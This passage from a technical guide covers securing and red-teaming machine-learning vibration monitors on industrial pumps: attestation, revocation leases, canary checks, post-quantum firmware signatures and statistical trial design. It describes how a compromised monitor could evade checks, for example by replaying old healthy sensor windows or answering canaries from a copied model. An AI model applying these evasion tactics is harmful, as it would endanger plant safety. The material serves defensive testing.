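Rollback protection prevents this. The device stores the lowest version number it will accept and raises that number as the manufacturer retires old versions. But if a new model misses faults, the operator can't return to a retired one until the manufacturer reissues it under a higher number.

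To compare a device with its manifest, the operator can use remote attestation, the device's signed evidence of what it is running. Oesch and colleagues describe several limits:

- The evidence covers one moment, and doesn't prove that later answers came from the approved model.
- Evidence about the main processor doesn't cover an attached accelerator.
- A hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file, proves little if an attacker controls the program that reports it.

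Defences can also interfere with one another. If a device randomly rescales its weights each time it starts to hinder side-channel measurements, the hash of the weights changes too. The operator would have to verify the original model and the program that rescales it instead.

Attestation also doesn't show where a model came from, so an approved device can still load a poisoned one. Microsoft therefore recommends checking provenance as well, meaning evidence of who built the model and how. Operators still need attestation, because a genuine model can run on a compromised device. Neither check shows whether the vibration reaching the accelerometer is genuine.

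### Credentials, leases and revocation

Each monitor should have its own credentials, which should allow it to do little more than report on its own pump. Oesch and colleagues add that no device in the field should be able to sign updates for the others. Otherwise, someone who steals one monitor could install a malicious model on all of them.

The manufacturer can revoke a stolen device's credentials, but a disconnected device may not receive the order. Microsoft suggests treating access as a lease that expires unless the device provides fresh evidence of its state. With a seven-day lease, a stolen monitor would lose access to protected keys within a week, unless the attacker had already extracted them or disabled the expiry check.

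A network failure lasting eight days would also end the lease on every healthy monitor, so the operator should decide in advance what a disconnected monitor may do. For example, it could keep raising alarms while staff stop using its "normal" results to postpone inspections.

### Canary inputs and false accusations

Canary inputs, tests with known correct answers, are most useful against a malicious official update, but a small set can easily miss one. If a malicious model gives a wrong answer to only one window in 100,000, 1,000 randomly chosen canaries have about a 1 percent chance of exposing it. A compromised device is especially likely to pass if the canaries arrive through a different channel from ordinary readings, or if the attacker has a copy of the original model to supply the right answers.

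A server could instead rerun the model on randomly chosen windows of real sensor data and compare its results with the monitor's. The 8-bit models in Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's experiments gave identical outputs on several generations of Raspberry Pi, so on similar hardware the server might be able to require an exact match. Each window from the pump is about 98 kilobytes, which limits how often a battery-powered sensor can send one. A compromised monitor could send an old, healthy window to match its false "normal" result. A technician who applies a known vibration to the accelerometer tests the sensor as well as the model, but can't do this every day.

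These checks also flag healthy devices. Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 monitors in the field, of which 10 are compromised. A check that flags 90 percent of compromised devices and 1 percent of healthy ones would flag 9 compromised monitors and about 100 healthy ones. Disconnecting every flagged device would needlessly leave about 100 pumps without a working monitor, and an attacker who knew the policy might try to trigger such disconnections.

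A less drastic response is to stop trusting a suspect monitor's "normal" results while still investigating its alarms. Staff can check the pump with a portable sensor until they have examined or replaced the monitor. This response suits a device that only gives warnings. If a suspect device can control the pump, the operator should remove that control first.

### Replacing signatures on long-lived equipment

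A monitor accepts an update only if it has the manufacturer's digital signature, so an attacker who could forge signatures could replace the model on every unit. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these methods in the first half of 2027.

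Industrial devices are harder to move to post-quantum cryptography because a monitor may check signatures using a key and a program that the manufacturer fixed in its chip. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) relays advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to prioritise firmware signatures and these fixed components, known as hardware roots of trust, because they may be impossible to update after purchase. The NSA also advises buyers to choose equipment with enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms, and to plan for replacing hardware that can't be updated.

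The new methods may need replacing too. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that research by Anthropic weakened the mathematical case for two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The research didn't lead to a practical attack, but the company is "somewhat less confident" in the standards' long-term security. A monitor that can use only ML-DSA for signatures might eventually have the same problem as one limited to an older method.

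For firmware, NSA slides recommend two other standardised methods, LMS and XMSS, which rely on hash functions instead of the mathematical problems behind ML-DSA. Each private key can make only a limited number of signatures. The manufacturer must reliably record which parts of the key it has used, because reusing one could let an attacker forge a signature.

A device normally gets a new signature method through an update signed with the old one. If attackers can already forge the old signature, they can install a method of their own. The manufacturer therefore has to make the change before anyone breaks the old method, and the device must then stop accepting signatures made with it. New devices could also require two signatures made by different methods, so that an attacker would have to break both.

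Manufacturers need to replace the encryption on their update links as well as the signatures. An attacker can record an encrypted model update today and read it later if the encryption fails, and replacing the signatures doesn't prevent this.

New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, so suitable products should become easier to find. An ordinary plant can put the same requirement in its contracts, but it probably shouldn't delay more basic work to do so. In *Tomorrow's quantum threat is today's open door* (2026), an opinion article published shortly before the December announcements, Nolen Johnson argues that simpler threats are more urgent in OT. The attacks on Minnesota's water systems support this view, since they didn't require forging a signature.

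### Building the test

An offline rig for the pump monitor needs a spare pump, a monitor with the same model and settings as the installed one, and the plant's own alarm rules and PLC program. CISA recommends starting with simple tests, which are quick to repeat, and moving to more realistic equipment later. Feeding recorded vibration into the model can rule out weak attacks within hours. Only a physical test shows whether the remaining attacks still work with the mounting, the accelerometer and the alarm rules in place.

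The operator should declare the attack budget before testing. It might allow two captured monitors, 50,000 queries, 100 hours of work and one device for shaking the pump. A separate test that gives the testers full knowledge of the model would show what a better-funded attacker might achieve.

The tester should know how each defence works and be free to change the attack if the first attempt fails. Oesch and colleagues point out that stopping a simple attack isn't enough. For instance, if the monitor compares vibration with pressure, the tester should look for a false vibration reading that is consistent with the real pressure.

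Once the tester has chosen the best attack, both sides should leave everything unchanged and run the final trials on new fault episodes. Otherwise the tester could report whichever version happened to do best, or the operator could adjust the alarm threshold until it stopped those particular attempts.

The final trials should test the defences together, and also with each one switched off in turn. Only a combined test can show whether the same attacks defeat several defences.

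### Reporting four results separately

An attack can succeed at one stage and fail at another, so the operator should report at least four results rather than a single score for how well the defences work.

| Result | Measurement on the pump rig |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | How often the tester's surrogate agrees with the monitor, calculated separately for normal running, overpressure and cavitation |
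| Evasion | Share of complete fault episodes in which the monitor never warns of the fault |
| Alarms | Share of attacks that set off any alarm, and the number of false alarms without an attack |
| Physical effect | Minutes of cavitation or excess pressure before a safeguard or a person stops the pump |

Of the attacks Chebolu and colleagues compared on hydraulic data, one most often succeeded in making a component look healthier than it was, but it also set off the alarm in at least 94.8 percent of cases. Its evasion score alone would have greatly overstated the danger. An attack may also deceive the monitor completely but cause no damage because the pressure switch stops the pump.

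The operator should also run fault episodes without an attack, and others with random shaking as strong as the attack. If random shaking hides cavitation as often as the attack does, the monitor has a reliability problem that anyone could exploit without a copied model.

### Choosing what to audit first

A plant with many sensors can't test every combination on a rig. With 17 channels, there are 3,213 groups of one to four channels. Testing each group against four models that rely on the data would require 12,852 trials, or about six months of continuous running at 20 minutes per trial.

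The visibility margin is the least evidence an attack must give the detector per unit of harm. It can help an operator decide what to test first, starting with the lowest margins. Calculating it takes about 85 microseconds for each combination of group and model, so a computer could rank all 12,852 combinations in about a second.

Chebolu and colleagues compared this order with three others on 680 cases, including 94 failures confirmed by a full simulated attack. The table gives the median number of failures found across five ways of dividing the data.

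| Order of checks | 10 checks | 25 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Closest to the alarm threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Strongest influence on the model's output | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Lowest visibility margin | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

Ranking cases by the margin found four failures in ten checks, while checking in random order found none. The random order was somewhat unlucky, since about 14 percent of cases were failures and ten random checks should find 1.4 on average. A simpler ranking, by how strongly the compromised channels influence the model's output, did about as well as the margin. An operator could therefore start with the simpler ranking and use the margin to learn where the detector is weak. Both require access to the plant's models. The experiment used recorded data, so neither has yet been shown to work on a physical rig.

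The advantage also shrinks as the number of checks grows. By 100 checks, random order had found almost as many failures as ordering by margin. Careful ordering matters most when each test is slow and expensive, as it would be on the pump rig. The operator should still choose a few tests at random, in case both rankings miss the same failures.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the tester attacks 60 separate fault episodes and hides none of them. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find the 95 percent upper bound, the operator looks for the rate $p$ at which 60 failures in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

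$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 0.049.$$

The upper bound is therefore about 5 percent. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the bound. A tighter bound requires many more trials, as the table shows for 20-minute episodes.

| Trials without a success | 95 percent upper bound | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 20 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 100 hours |
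| 2,995 | 0.1% | 42 days |

If the attack hides even one episode in 60, the upper bound rises to about 8 percent. Even a bound of 5 percent may leave considerable risk, because an attacker with a 4.9 percent success rate has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The operator should therefore consider how many attempts an attacker could make before someone noticed.

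The calculation requires independent trials. Sixty consecutive windows from one episode of cavitation are closer to a single trial, because a disturbance that fails in one window will probably fail in the next. The tester should restart the fault for each trial, vary the pump's speed and load, and remount the accelerometer between some trials. If the company has many monitors, the trials should include several of them.

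The bound applies only to the attack and rig conditions tested. A different vibration might succeed every time. A new model, preprocessing program or alarm threshold also makes the old result unreliable, so the operator should repeat the trials after each change.
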